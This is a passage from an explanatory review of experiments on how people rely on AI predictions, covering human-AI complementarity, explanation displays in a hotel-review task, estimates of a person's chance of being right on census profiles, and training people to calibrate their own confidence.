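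A recent experiment found much the same thing on harder questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025, to questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Software then chose between the human and AI answers based on each side's calibrated confidence. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the people's majority answer on 49.9% and the best combination on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to confirm it.

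People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited how much combining their answers could improve on the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On a subset where the AI was least confident, people were even less accurate than the AI, with 28.4% correct compared with 37.7%. Low confidence scores marked questions that were hard for both people and the AI.

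### A task on which any extra reliance helped

In the hotel-review experiment in Lai and Tan's 2019 paper *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, by contrast, the model was far more accurate (87%) than people without help (51.1%). Eighty participants saw each display, and each participant judged 20 reviews.

Each extra 10 points of switching on this task should add about 3.6 points to accuracy, compared with one point on the IBM profiles. Lai and Tan collected only one answer per review, so the switching figures in the last column are estimates obtained by rearranging the formula.

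| Display | Accuracy | Implied switch percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.1% | – |
| Prediction alone | 61.9% | 30% |
| Prediction with two similar reviews | 69.7% | 52% |
| Prediction with important words shaded | 72.5% | 60% |
| Prediction with a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% | 65% |

The estimates seem realistic. If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, a switch percentage of 60% would make them agree with the model on about 80% of reviews. People who saw the shaded words agreed with it on 78.7%.

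Because the model was so much more accurate than the participants, even misleading information about it could help them. Lai and Tan falsely told one group that the model was right only 50% of the time. This group followed the model more than people who heard nothing about its accuracy, and their decisions were significantly more accurate. When the researchers clarified the false figure by adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants' accuracy fell by about seven points (p = .003).

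Zhang and colleagues are mostly right that these displays increased reliance indiscriminately. However, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones with all five displays that Lai and Tan checked. The difference was significant for two, the statement of 87% accuracy and a version that shaded words at random. There is no obvious reason why random shading should help people spot errors, so this pattern is weak evidence that the displays helped them do so.

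### Choosing the right cases within a band

The formula assumes that people can't tell, among profiles with the same score, which ones the model got wrong. If they can, they may do much better. In the low band of the first example, the person was right on 52% of profiles and the model on 55%. Suppose their errors are unrelated, and the person switches in half of the disagreements when the model is right but only a tenth when it is wrong. The person would then switch in 31% of all disagreements, almost the same as before, but final accuracy would be 63% instead of 53%.

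The confidence score can't help with this choice, because it is the same for every profile in question, and experiments have given little sign that attribution charts can help. But people might choose well if they knew when their own first answer was likely to be right. Papantonis and Belle found that accuracy rose most when the person was unsure and the model was confident, which suggests that both kinds of confidence matter. Two further experiments on the 1994 census records tried to use the person's confidence.

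### Estimating the person's chance of being right

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) used software to estimate how likely each participant was to judge a given profile correctly. They used this estimate instead of participants' stated confidence, which was unrelated to accuracy in a small preliminary study.

Participants first judged 20 profiles, each with five attributes. The software fitted a decision tree to their answers and turned it into if-then rules, which participants could edit to match how they thought they were deciding. For each new profile, the software then found the ten most similar people in the training data, whose incomes it knew, and used the rules to work out what the participant would have answered for them. The estimate was the average of this quantity over the ten:

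w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

Here c is 1 if the rules give the right answer for the similar person and 0 otherwise. A right answer counts as 1 for an identical profile, 0.75 for a profile at a distance of 2, and little more than 0.5 for a very different profile.

In a trial with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 81% of participants' later answers. When only the person or the model was right, comparing the person's estimated chance of being right with the model's confidence identified the right one 76% of the time. A simpler rule, trusting the model whenever its confidence was above 70%, did so 67% of the time.

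The main experiment had 289 participants in five groups. Everyone judged another 20 profiles, of which the model got 14 right. One group had no help and another saw the model's prediction with its confidence score. The remaining three used the new estimates in different ways:

| Group | What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Only the profile | 72.1% |
| Confidence score | The prediction and its score | 72.0% |
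| Both chances | The prediction, the model's chance of being right and their own | 75.8% |
| Changing order | The prediction at once if the model's chance was higher, otherwise only after giving their own answer | 76.7% |
| Hidden prediction | LIME bars, with the prediction hidden if their own chance was higher | 75.4% |

Showing the confidence score alone again did not improve accuracy. The group with the changing order was significantly more accurate than the group with the score (p = .027), with about one more correct answer in every 20. The other two new displays did not improve accuracy significantly (p = .078 for each). The improvement came mainly from people following fewer wrong predictions, and those with the new displays were not significantly less likely to follow correct ones.

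This setting was better suited to calibration than the IBM one, because people were slightly more accurate than the model. Ma and colleagues report that people without help were right on about 80% of the profiles the model got right, which implies they were also right on a little over half of those it got wrong. Perfect switching between person and model would therefore have reached about 86% accuracy. The best display closed roughly a third of the gap between 72% and 86%.

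It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the estimates. People in the changing-order group had to answer before seeing some of the predictions, while those in the confidence group always saw the prediction at once. Thinking first may have helped regardless of whether the software picked the right profiles, and about half of the changing-order group said the procedure made them think harder. A group that answered first on randomly chosen profiles would have separated the two explanations. The display of both chances tests the estimates more directly, but its advantage was less certain, and a quarter of the people who saw it said they ignored the figures.

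Ma and colleagues emphasise that their displays helped when the model was wrong but confident. The model made such errors on only two of the 20 profiles, and every participant saw the same two.

### Training people to judge their own confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's own sense of when they were right. They measured this sense much as researchers measure a model's calibration, by averaging the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins.

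Their first study, with 94 people, compared predictions with and without a confidence score. As in the IBM experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly. People who saw the score followed fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more correct ones. In both groups, people with larger gaps between confidence and accuracy made more of both mistakes.

A second study, with 241 people and no model, tested three ways to narrow the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. One group had to say why their answers might be wrong, another placed small bets on their answers, and a third practised on 20 profiles with feedback on whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. The first and third methods narrowed the gap. The first also made the task more tiring, so the researchers chose the feedback method for their final study.

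In that study, all 117 participants gave a first answer and then saw the model's prediction and confidence score. The 57 who had received the feedback training were more likely than the other 60 to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the model. They also rejected fewer correct predictions, and their final accuracy was higher than both the other group's and the model's 75%.

Better reliance probably explains little of this. The trained group was already right on 78% of profiles before seeing advice, significantly more than the untrained group, and its accuracy did not rise significantly after the advice. In the formula, then, the training raised h. The trained group saw the right answers to its 20 practice profiles, so people could learn about incomes as well as about themselves, while the untrained group had only a short demonstration. The most direct test of whether people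 chose well between their own answer and the model's is how often they ended up right when the two answers differed, and the groups did not differ significantly on this.

Trained people also made more errors than untrained ones when the model had high confidence in a wrong prediction or low confidence in a correct one, because they focused more on whether they or the model was more confident. Such cases are the minority with a well-calibrated model, so this habit should still improve accuracy on average. Testing this would require an experiment that gives both groups the same practice profiles and answers, but tells only one group how well their confidence had matched their accuracy.
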